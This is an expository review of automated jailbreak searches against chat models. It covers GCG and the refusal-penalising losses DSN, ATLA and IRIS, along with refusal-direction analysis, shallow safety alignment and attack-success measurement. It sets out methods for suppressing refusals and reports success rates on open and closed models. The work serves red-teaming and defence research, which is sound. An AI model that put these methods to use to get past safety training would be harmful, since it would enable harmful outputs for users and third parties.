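# Penalising refusals in adversarial attacks on language models, and training refusals that withstand it

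## How models learn to refuse and how adversarial triggers are found

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, and most developers also train it to turn down requests for harmful help. A refusal is a reply that declines or sidesteps a request, such as "I cannot help with that". Since 2023, researchers have published programs that automatically search for a short string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Papers call such a string an adversarial trigger when it is added to the request, or a suffix when it comes at the end. Since 2024, several of these searches have also penalised refusals themselves. How well the searches work is evidence of how firmly training has fixed refusals in a model, but interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse.

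### What safety fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Safety fine-tuning then shifts the probabilities so that a refusal is the most likely continuation of a harmful request.

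Developers do this in two main ways. One uses example answers: people or other models write suitable replies, and training raises the probability of each token in them by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the example answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The other, preference optimisation, starts from comparisons. A person or a model looks at two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to those choices and then train the chat model to write replies that score well on it; direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate preference model and trains on the pairs. With example answers the model only ever sees text that somebody wanted it to imitate. RLHF scores text that the model itself has produced, bad replies included.

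*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method of the same name from the AI company Anthropic that uses both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers had a model trained only for helpfulness answer harmful prompts, criticise each answer against one of 16 written principles, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model produced pairs of replies, and a second model chose the less harmful reply in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

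Bai and colleagues were partly motivated by a problem with refusals in Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant. It often met sensitive questions with a canned "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. They therefore distinguished "evasive" replies from refusals that engage with the request and explain the objection, and told the raters who compared the finished models to prefer the explained kind when both were equally harmless. Attack papers have since dropped the distinction. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) uses "evasive response" for refusals in general, which makes sense for an attacker because either kind of refusal means the attack failed.

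Neither kind of training specifies how far into the reply the change should reach, and in many models it does not reach far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared the safety-trained model with its base model at each position $k$ of the answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

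$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

In both the Llama and the Gemma models tested, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later. The openings were nearly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

In a second experiment, the base model Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the same instructions harmfully. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. After pretraining, the model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so a small change from fine-tuning can be enough if it makes the opening likely. As they forced the safety-trained models to begin with more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful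 replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

Their explanation is that people who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to comply and then refuses. Under RLHF, they add, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write after one.

The pattern persisted after the models of 2024, but safety training does not always produce it. *SafeSteer* (2026) attributes the failure of one variant of its method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safeguards were still concentrated in the first few output tokens. By contrast, *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow alignment as the known state of current models, but its own model's training-induced divergence extends across an assessment stage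 before the decision to answer. Both counterexamples come from papers evaluating their own methods, and a large divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, not that an attacker cannot get past the change.

### Searching for a trigger

A trigger attack has a request, a trigger, and a target opening: the first words of a compliant reply, typically a phrase of assent followed by a restatement of the request. The attacker leaves the request alone and varies the trigger until the model is likely to begin with the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote this down as the target loss

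$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request, trigger}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{request, trigger}, t_{<i}),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the target. If the model would begin with the target half the time, the loss is about 0.7; if it would do so once in a thousand tries, about 6.9. Wang and Qi state the same loss as an average over the $n$ tokens, which changes its scale and leaves the best trigger for a given target where it was.

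Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a complete harmful answer, because that would require one specific wording when many would do, and the resulting trigger would suit only one request. Targeting the first token alone is too loose, because a trigger could produce an affirmative first word by changing the subject. An opening that restates the request keeps the reply on topic. The attack then depends on the model continuing as it began, which Qi and colleagues argue is what shallow safety training allows.

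Zou and colleagues search for triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token of the current trigger to estimate, with little compute, which single-token swaps are most likely to lower the loss. It then measures the true loss for a random sample of those swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats.

GCG is a white-box attack because computing gradients requires the model's weights. Zou and colleagues also searched for a universal trigger, one that would work on every request, by summing the loss over 25 requests. The trigger they found for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. The one for Vicuna-7B, a model with lighter safety training, succeeded on 98%.

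The weights of a closed model such as GPT-4 are not public, but an attacker can try a transfer attack, which means optimising the trigger on an open model and sending it to the closed one. Zou and colleagues reported success rates for this attack of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a success if any of several triggers worked.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the procedure across 13 open models and found that triggers transferred inconsistently. On three models that had gone through preference optimisation, the transferred triggers did not raise the rate of harmful answers on average. Even triggers optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the rate by only 4 points. Attacks succeeded faster and more often on models trained on example answers. Some of these models had looked safe in ordinary testing.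 One that Meade and colleagues trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests without triggers, compared with zero for Llama2-7B-Chat itself.

Later results on Llama-2-7B-Chat count against the conclusion that preference optimisation produces robust refusals and imitation does not. Wang and Qi report success on 99.5% of requests with a modified loss, and 66% with plain GCG. Their results differ from those of Meade and colleagues partly because of the tests. Wang and Qi searched for a separate trigger for each request, while Meade and colleagues wanted one trigger for 25 requests, and the two teams judged replies differently. Still, Meade and colleagues measured how hard triggers were to find with the search method of that time, and they explicitly did not claim that no such triggers exist.

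### Counting successes

The figures above are attack success rates (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give the formal definition for an attack that produces $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ meant to elicit a harmful behaviour $y$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The experimenter chooses both $T$ and $c$. Mazeika and colleagues found that with the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, changing $T$ alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%, and there was no standard value across papers.

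The method of judging success matters more. Early GCG experiments used refusal matching, which counts any reply as a success, even a useless one, if it contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) has 29 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal". Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, and subtracted the success rate of the same requests without a trigger. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to recognise replies that carry out the behaviour or clearly try to. They counted failed attempts because they wanted to measure whether a model attempts the behaviour separately from how well it performs it.

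AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for GCG, recurs throughout this literature. It has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Most later papers use the instructions, which are repetitive. Meade and colleagues noted that 25 of them contain the word "bomb" and used a more varied subset of 50.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 400 are text and 110 come with an image. Its test set is separate from the examples researchers may use to tune their attacks and defences. A hundred of the text behaviours include background material that makes the request specific, and models failed on these considerably more often. In a small check, one HarmBench author used a search engine to look for answers to two sets of twenty requests. The author found answers to ten of the requests sampled from AdvBench and to none of those with background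 material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised measure of refusal under attack.

### From the prompt to the loss

The target loss rewards a compliant opening but has no term that penalises refusal. People attacked refusal directly with manually written prompts before there were losses that did so. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) described "refusal suppression", in which the prompt forbids apologies, disclaimers and a list of words common in refusals, and then makes the request. Wei et al. had only black-box access through a chat interface and labelled every reply by hand.

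With refusal suppression, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts and Claude v1.3 to 16%, compared with 3% and 0% for the prompts alone. Inverting the rules so that the prompt invited an apology reduced the rate to zero on both models, which is good evidence that the content of the rules caused the effect, not just the presence of odd instructions. The sample is small, however, so 25% represents only eight answers.

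Wei and colleagues attribute the effect to competing objectives. Training to follow instructions makes the tokens that usually start a refusal less likely, so the model opens with something else. Pretraining then favours continuing from that opening over abruptly reversing it. Qi and colleagues later gave a similar account in terms of token depth.

Later work moved the idea from the prompt into the loss by adding a refusal penalty to the target loss. Wang and Qi's penalty acts on the probabilities of output tokens. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduced a penalty that acts on the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer.

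To penalise refusal there, one needs a way to read it off a vector, and the usual one is the refusal direction of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For a layer $l$ it is the mean hidden state over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests minus the mean over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of harmless ones:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} h^{(l)}(x),$$

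with $h^{(l)}(x)$ taken at a fixed position after the end of the request. The further a new prompt's hidden state extends along $r^{(l)}$, the stronger the measured tendency to refuse.

The formula groups requests by harmfulness, but models sometimes answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the mean over prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean over prompts that it did, so the direction depends on the model's behaviour. Two papers can therefore use "the refusal direction" of a model to refer to slightly different vectors.

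Several kinds of evidence support different claims about how brittle learned refusals are. Formal analysis of a loss can establish what minimising it rewards, but not whether a search will succeed in minimising it. A successful attack proves that a trigger exists for that model under that judge, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, as the history of Llama 2 shows. Studies of judges measure how many of the counted successes contain a harmful answer. Studies of model internals can support a causal claim about refusal when researchers change a hidden state and the behaviour changes with it, but a correlation between the two does not establish the mechanism. Defence trials compare a model before and after new training, usually on attacks that the defence's designers picked, so they show a gain only against those attacks. Independent tests, in which outsiders design an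 attack for the particular defence, come closest to showing what a determined attacker could do, although on a deployed product they measure the model together with any filters its operator has added.

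## What a penalty on refusals adds to the attacker's objective

The target loss measures how likely a model is to begin with one particular compliant opening. An attacker would accept any compliant reply, and a trigger can make that opening likely without getting the model to comply. Three attacks add a refusal penalty to the loss to narrow this gap: DSN, named after the paper *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024); ATLA (Adversarial Trigger Learning with Augmented objectives), by Wang and Qi; and IRIS (Inhibiting Refusals for Improved Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Suffix), by Huang and colleagues. DSN and ATLA also change how much each token of the target counts.

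### How a low loss can hide a refusal

Suppose an attacker compares two triggers on the same four-token target. With trigger A, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, each conditional on the tokens before it. With trigger B, it gives every token 0.469. Both triggers have an average loss of 0.76, but the model opens with the target's first token only 5% of the time under A, compared with 47% under B. If the rest of the probability goes to refusals, A fails 19 times out of 20.

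The probability of the complete target is about 4.8% with either trigger, and the target loss measures this correctly. B's advantage comes from replies that start like the target and then continue in different words. These replies may be just as harmful, but the loss does not count them.

Zhou and colleagues call this problem "token shift" and attribute it to averaging the loss over tokens. But A and B also have the same total loss, so the problem is more that all tokens count equally, while the first one often decides whether the model refuses. Averaging does make the loss look more reassuring on long targets. If the first token has probability 0.05 and the next 19 have 0.99 each, the average loss falls to 0.16, but the model still opens with the target's first token only 5% of the time.

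To check whether this matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues ran GCG with the ordinary loss, sampled 50 triggers at regular intervals and measured the attack success rate of each. The trigger with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either in the final batch or over the whole run. Refusal matching and the HarmBench classifier agreed on this for the final batch. The target loss therefore ranks triggers imperfectly. The experiment is weaker evidence that token shift is the reason, because it compares loss over the whole target without separating out the first token.

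Huang and colleagues had a different reason to doubt the loss. They found that triggers optimised for a single request succeeded more often, on average, across a set of 50 requests than on the request used in the search. They offer three explanations: the search ends far from the best trigger and its results vary a lot between runs, some requests are better to search on than others, and the target loss may be "poorly conditioned", so that minimising it leads to bad solutions. Only the last is a fault in the loss. They also argue that an optimal trigger for a request could not do worse on it than a trigger found elsewhere. That holds only if the trigger with the lowest loss is also the most likely to satisfy the judge, and the example of A and B shows why it might not be.

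### Giving some tokens more weight

One repair keeps the target and changes the weights. If $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th token, Wang and Qi replace the plain average with

$$L^{e}=\sum_{i} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}.$$

The weights are a softmax of the losses, so the least likely tokens get the most weight. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how uneven the weights are. A very large value gives the ordinary average, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the least likely token. At a temperature of 1, the first token in case A gets 87% of the weight and the loss rises to 2.60. In case B all the weights are equal and the loss stays at 0.76. An attacker using the weighted loss would therefore prefer B.

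This weighting picks out the hardest token wherever it is. If the 0.05 in case A moved to third place, the weighted loss would still be 2.60, although the model would write the first two target tokens 98% of the time. The method still helps with token shift because a safety-trained model's hardest token is usually near the start. Wang and Qi averaged token losses across 50 targets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that "Sure" had a much higher loss than any other token. On the more lightly trained Vicuna-7B, more of the weight went to tokens that set up step-by-step instructions.

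They justify the weighting by arguing that format tokens such as "Sure" and "step" do not depend on the request, so a trigger that promotes them should carry over to requests the search never used. They also think that a model that has adopted the format will readily fill in the content, because pretraining has made it much better at filling in blanks than safety fine-tuning has made it at refusing. They acknowledge that the weighting also makes replies rigid. When a request asked for a program, the model sometimes still wrote numbered instructions in prose.

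Zhou and colleagues weight tokens by position instead. Their cosine schedule multiplies token $i$ of a sequence of length $H$ by

$$c_i = 0.5 + 0.5\cos\!\left(\frac{i}{H}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right),$$

which falls from nearly 1 at the start to 0.5 at the end. In the equations of the 2024 preprint, however, these weights multiply the probabilities inside the logarithm:

$$-\log \prod_i c_i\, p_i = -\sum_i \log p_i \;-\; \sum_i \log c_i .$$

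The second sum contains no probabilities, so it is the same for every trigger and cannot change which trigger has the lowest loss. With four tokens, it adds 1.26 to both A and B. To have the effect that Zhou and colleagues describe, the weights would have to multiply the token losses, as in $-\sum_i c_i \log p_i$. That gives 2.90 for A and 2.28 for B, which favours B, though much less strongly than the softmax does.

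The error may be only in the notation. The preprint tests a variant with the cosine schedule and no refusal penalty, which would be identical to plain GCG under the printed equation. A consistent difference between the variant and GCG would therefore suggest that the code weights the losses. The published version of *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cosine schedule as one of the attack's two components, so the objection is to the preprint's formula and not to using a schedule.

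### What the penalty adds

Reweighting still compares the model's output with a single target. A refusal penalty adds information about the replies that the target leaves out. In general form, the attacker looks for a trigger $x$ that minimises

$$L(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) + \lambda\, R(x),$$

where $R$ is the refusal penalty and $\lambda$ its weight. Zhou and colleagues write their objective in this form. Wang and Qi put the weight on the target loss, and Huang and colleagues divide a fixed total between the two terms, but multiplying a whole objective by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so the three versions differ only in their choice of $R$ and of target loss. None of them changes the search. Zhou and colleagues also used their loss with AutoDAN, a method that looks for readable triggers, and Huang and colleagues combined theirs with a genetic algorithm.

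$R$ can distinguish between triggers that have the same target loss. Suppose that two triggers both give the target's first token a probability of 5%, so the target loss on that token is 3.00 in both cases. Under the first trigger, the probability of a refusal is 90%. Under the second it is 10%, and the other 85% goes to compliant openings that the attacker did not think of, such as "Here" or "To do this". If $R$ is $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of refusing, it is 2.30 for the first trigger and 0.11 for the second.

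Wang and Qi give a related argument about sampling. A chat model often picks its next token at random from several likely ones, so a trigger optimised towards one compliant opening can still fail if the second most likely opening is a refusal. An attacker cannot list every acceptable opening and raise the probability of each, but can favour all of them together by penalising refusals.

How much the penalty adds depends on the model. If every alternative to the target's first token were a refusal, $q$ would equal $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. The penalty would then be $-\log p$, which is the same as the first-token loss, so it would only give that token extra weight. A comparison with plain GCG cannot show whether an improvement comes from this extra weight or from penalising refusals. Removing one component at a time is more informative. When Wang and Qi did this, they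 found that both the weighting and the penalty reduced the number of tries the search needed.

The penalty would also be a poor objective by itself, because any reply without a refusal scores well on it, even an irrelevant one. The attack still needs the target loss to keep the reply relevant to the request.

### Refusal phrases

Zhou and colleagues penalise a list of phrases, such as "sorry, i cannot" and "unethical". They reason that harmful answers vary widely with the request, while refusals are "more constrained and predictable", so refusals are the easier category to describe in a loss. In outline, and leaving aside how the phrases divide into tokens, their penalty is

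$$R_{\text{DSN}} = -\sum_{y\in K}\sum_i \log\big(1-q_i(y)\big),$$

where $K$ is the list and $q_i(y)$ is the probability that the model produces phrase $y$ at position $i$ of its reply. The formula slides each phrase along the reply and adds a cost wherever the phrase is likely.

The function $-\log(1-q)$ is an unlikelihood loss, which researchers first used in training to steer language models away from unwanted text. The more obvious penalty, $\log q$, is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed, and it has no lower limit. Cutting a refusal's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers $\log q$ by 6.9, which reduces the attacker's loss as much as raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 1. A search could therefore keep reducing its loss by making a negligible refusal even rarer, and never make the model comply. With the unlikelihood loss, the same cut lowers the penalty by only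 0.001.

A model gives each token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The table compares how strongly three possible penalties push down the score of a refusal token, measured by the slope of each penalty with respect to that score. The last column is for the form that ATLA uses.

| Probability $q$ of the refusal token | Minimising $\log q$ | Minimising $-\log(1-q)$ | Minimising $q$ |
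|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The unlikelihood loss is steepest when the model is nearly certain to refuse, which is where an attack on a well-trained model begins, whereas reversed cross-entropy is steepest once the refusal has almost disappeared. GCG uses these slopes only to shortlist token swaps, so the table shows how each penalty guides the search but does not predict the outcome.

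A penalty based on a list of phrases misses refusals that use other words. It can also penalise compliance, since a harmful answer that ends with a disclaimer may contain a word like "unethical".

### The word "I"

Wang and Qi collected 24 strings that often occur in refusals and concluded that no list could be complete. They looked for something the strings had in common, and settled on the word "I". Their penalty is the average probability of that word over the $n$ positions of the target:

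$$R_{\text{ATLA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{"I"} \mid \text{request, trigger}, t_{<i}).$$

To test the proxy, Wang and Qi generated 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and counted how often the word appeared in Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. It appeared in every reply to a harmful request, most commonly three times and in some replies six times. Most replies to harmless requests did not contain it, and the rest contained it once or twice. They infer that penalising the word mostly affects how the model responds to harmful requests.

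They acknowledge that the proxy errs in both directions, since "Sure, I can assist you" contains "I" and the refusal "Sorry, we can not" does not. One of their own 24 strings is just "Sorry", which lacks it too. The counts also come from a single model that suits the proxy unusually well. Qi and colleagues found that nearly all its refusals open with "I". A model whose refusals tend to open with "Sorry" or "This request" would be a harder test.

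The formula also fits its stated purpose less well than it seems to. Wang and Qi penalise the word "I" at every position because it occurs at different places in different refusals. But each probability in the sum is conditional on the target's own earlier tokens $t_{<i}$. The second term, for example, measures how likely "I" is after the target's first token, typically "Sure", rather than after "Sorry". Only the first term registers an ordinary refusal, and only if the refusal begins with "I". The later terms penalise a model that starts to comply and then breaks off with something like "I cannot". That helps an attacker, but it addresses a different failure from an ordinary refusal.

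Averaging over positions also brings back the problem that the weighted target loss was meant to solve. With a 20-token target, eliminating a 90% chance of opening with "I" lowers the penalty by just 0.045. A larger weight on the penalty would make up for the small scale, but it would increase the contribution of later positions by the same factor. And because the penalty is a plain probability, it gives the search little guidance when the model is almost certain to refuse, as the table shows, so the search must then rely mostly on the weighted target loss. Wang and Qi use that loss without the penalty for another kind of attack, in which the trigger makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions.

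### The refusal direction

Huang and colleagues noticed that a few triggers, fewer than one in ten, worked on many requests and several models, even though the search had used only one of each. A trigger that only forced a specific output should not work so widely. They suspected that these triggers were switching off a general refusal mechanism, and designed IRIS to search for that effect directly, without using the wording of refusals.

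They take the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, scale it to length 1 and call it $\hat r$. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{IRIS}} = \sum_{h} (\hat r^{\top} h)^2,$$

where $h$ runs over the model's hidden states at the last token of the input, across all its layers. The product $\hat r^{\top}h$ is the hidden state's projection on the refusal direction. The penalty requires no list of phrases, and the attacker can compute it before the model has written a word. It does require access to the hidden states, and it is only as good as the assumption that this direction controls refusal.

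Because the penalty squares the projection, a projection of −2 is penalised as much as one of +2, and the penalty is lowest when the hidden state has no component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues produce this state when they edit the refusal direction out of a model, but it need not resemble the state that a harmless request produces. If harmless requests had an average projection of −2 and harmful ones +4, the penalty would favour triggers that moved a harmful request's projection towards 0, but would rise again if a trigger pushed it below 0. Squaring also gives large projections disproportionate weight, so layers where the hidden states are large can dominate the sum.

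Later work supports penalising the projection onto the refusal direction more than it supports the exact formula IRIS uses. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Kolter, Risteski and colleagues, 2025) found that triggers which push hidden states more strongly away from the refusal direction transfer better to other prompts and models. This is a correlation between transfer and the strength of the push, whereas the IRIS penalty stops rewarding a push once the projection reaches zero.

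IRIS also changes the target. Huang and colleagues replace the standard phrase of assent with the reply the model gives when they remove the refusal direction from its hidden states. They suspected that the ordinary loss was hard to minimise partly because the target was badly chosen, and the new target uses wording the model is already inclined to produce. In their tests, standard phrases led to slightly weaker triggers. They also tried to locate refusal with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to separate hidden states into individual concepts, but attacks based on it were consistently weaker than those based on the refusal direction.

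### What ATLA's convergence proof establishes

Wang and Qi support the weighted target loss with a theorem. After $T$ updates, the expected error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. They note that the ordinary loss has the same rate, so the theorem cannot explain why ATLA needed less than a tenth as many tries as GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Update speed doesn't explain it either, because ATLA's updates took slightly longer.

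The theorem's assumptions are also far from the conditions of the attack. The theorem requires a convex loss, which has no local minima where a search could get stuck, and a convex set of possible solutions. It then bounds the error at the average of all the solutions visited. But a trigger is a string of separate tokens, and the average of two strings is not a string. There is also no reason to expect a language model's loss to be convex in its input. Huang and colleagues found that searches end far from the best trigger, and in different places on different runs, as one would expect of a problem with many poor local minima.

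Even on its own terms, the bound does not favour the weighted loss. The constant is

$$2m\sqrt{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\big)},$$

where $m$ is the number of groups over which the weights are spread and the $B$ terms limit the size of the solution, the slope and the loss. It grows faster than $m$ itself, so spreading the weights over more groups weakens the guarantee. The proof adapts earlier results on training models to do well on the worst-off group in their data, which makes the weighting a reasonable thing to try. The case that it speeds up the search rests on the experiments.

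### Behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove

A better loss helps an attacker only if there are triggers to find. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue that training cannot rule out such triggers if it weakens a bad behaviour without removing it altogether (as summarised by Wang and Qi).

A simple model shows how a limit of this kind can arise. Suppose that a chat model behaves like a mixture of two text generators: a harmful one with weight $a$ and a harmless one with weight $1-a$. Each sentence of a prompt is then evidence about which generator is at work, and by Bayes' rule the odds after a prompt $s$ are

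$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(s)}{P_{\text{harmless}}(s)}.$$

Suppose $a$ is one in a thousand and every sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the harmful generator. Ten sentences then bring the odds to about even. If further training reduces $a$ to one in a million, the attacker needs 20 sentences, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt. No prompt would work if $a$ were exactly zero.

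The argument holds only if the two generators are distinguishable, so that some sentences are more likely under the harmful one, and the attacker can write a long enough prompt. If the best available sentences were only 1.1 times as likely under the harmful generator, the first case would take 73 sentences instead of ten. In this model, defenders gain more by making harmful behaviour hard to evoke than by making it rarer in ordinary use.

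The mixture assumption is the most open to dispute. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a single network, and nothing guarantees that the resulting model acts as if it contained an unchanged harmful generator that produces a small share of the output. Qi and colleagues' experiments with forced openings somewhat support the assumption for models with shallow safety training. The assumption is less plausible for a model whose training has also changed what it does after a harmful opening.

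Another problem is that no standard language model, however well trained, can meet the safety condition that training remove the behaviour "altogether", because such models give every token some probability above zero. Under the result, models differ only in how long a prompt is needed to produce the behaviour, and that length could exceed what a model accepts as input or what its operator allows.

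The mixture argument proves that a prompt exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it. Its prompts work by accumulating text typical of the harmful generator, whereas GCG and its successors find short strings that are mostly nonsense. The argument gives no reason to expect that such strings exist for a particular model, or that a refusal penalty would help a search find them.

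## Attack experiments on open models and their transfer to closed ones

The case for a refusal penalty depends on whether it helps searches find better triggers. The cleanest test would run the same search on the same requests with and without the penalty, changing nothing else. ATLA, DSN and IRIS each changed something else along with the penalty, so their advantage over plain GCG can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Their success rates also measure different things.

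### Gains over GCG on open models

Wang and Qi drew 200 requests at random from AdvBench and searched for a separate trigger for each. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ATLA found a working trigger for 99.5% of the requests and GCG for 66.0%. ATLA needed 41 forward passes on average and GCG 534, where each pass scores a batch of candidate triggers. Failed searches count as 1,000 passes, the limit for this model, and contribute 340 of GCG's average of 534. Among successful searches, the averages are about 36 and 294, so ATLA still needed only about an eighth as many passes. Within the first 100 passes, ATLA had succeeded on 91.5% of requests and GCG on 9%.

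The difference was much smaller on models that were easier to attack. On Vicuna-7B, GCG already succeeded 99.1% of the time, so ATLA could improve only the speed, from 19 passes to 4. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, GCG succeeded 97% of the time and ATLA 99%. When Wang and Qi gave Mistral the long safety instructions that normally accompany Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell to 87.1%, while ATLA's stayed at 98.7%. Some of these percentages cannot be shares of 200 requests, so the paper must have averaged or counted differently, but a few tenths of a point would not change the comparison.

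Part of the speed-up may come from where the search begins. ATLA succeeded in 15 of 20 runs from GCG's standard starting string, while GCG succeeded in 7. ATLA did better from each of four random strings, succeeding in 17 to 20 of 20 runs. Wang and Qi report GCG's results only from the standard string, so GCG might also have done better from another one.

Zhou and colleagues gave DSN the harder task of finding one trigger that works on many requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, DSN beat GCG in both the average and the best run, whether success was judged by refusal matching or by the HarmBench classifier. On Vicuna and Mistral, both attacks came close to 100% success, so the results there don't show which is better.

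They then tested both attacks on five more open models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, using three sets of requests. By the HarmBench classifier, DSN had a higher success rate than GCG in all 15 comparisons, by 16 percentage points on average. The smallest and largest gains were both on Llama-3-8B. On AdvBench, which supplied the requests for the search, the success rate was 59% with GCG and 62% with DSN. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests not used in the search, it was 34% with GCG and 69% with DSN.

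DSN's triggers may generalise better, or one GCG trigger may have been poor by chance. More runs would help show which, but a single run on Llama-2-7B-Chat took about 60 hours on one graphics card with either loss. The 15 comparisons are also less independent than they look, because the triggers for each model came from the same searches on AdvBench.

Zhou and colleagues put the DSN loss into AutoDAN, which searches for readable triggers, and tested it on Vicuna and Mistral. They left Llama out of the results because AutoDAN failed on it with or without the DSN loss.

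Huang and colleagues report the largest gain. They searched for a separate trigger for each of 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used Llama Guard 2 as the judge. GCG succeeded on 2% of the requests and IRIS on 58%. SCAV, an earlier attack that also acts on hidden states but reads them with a trained classifier, succeeded on 4%. They then tested each IRIS trigger on other open models, with the request it was found for. The IRIS triggers worked on 82% of requests on Vicuna and 90% on two versions of Mistral, compared with 8% to 44% for GCG's triggers. On Llama 2, the IRIS triggers worked on only 8%.

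### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

IRIS combines its penalty with a new target text. Huang and colleagues tested the penalty with the standard target, which makes it possible to separate most of the effect:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard target, no penalty (GCG) | 2% |
| Standard target, with penalty | 50% |
| New target, with penalty (IRIS) | 58% |
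| New target, no penalty | not reported |

Adding the penalty to the standard target raised the rate by 48 points. Changing the target as well added another eight points, or four requests out of 50. The missing fourth result, for the new target without the penalty, isn't needed to measure the penalty's effect with the standard target, because the first two rows both use that target. It would still help show whether the new target could achieve much of the gain alone, since the effects of the two changes need not add up.

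The 48-point gain is too large to be due to chance in 50 requests, but it may be somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues tried several penalty weights and two layers for extracting the refusal direction, then picked the ones that worked best on Llama 3. Tuning the weight changed the success rate by six points, so such choices probably explain only a small part of the gain.

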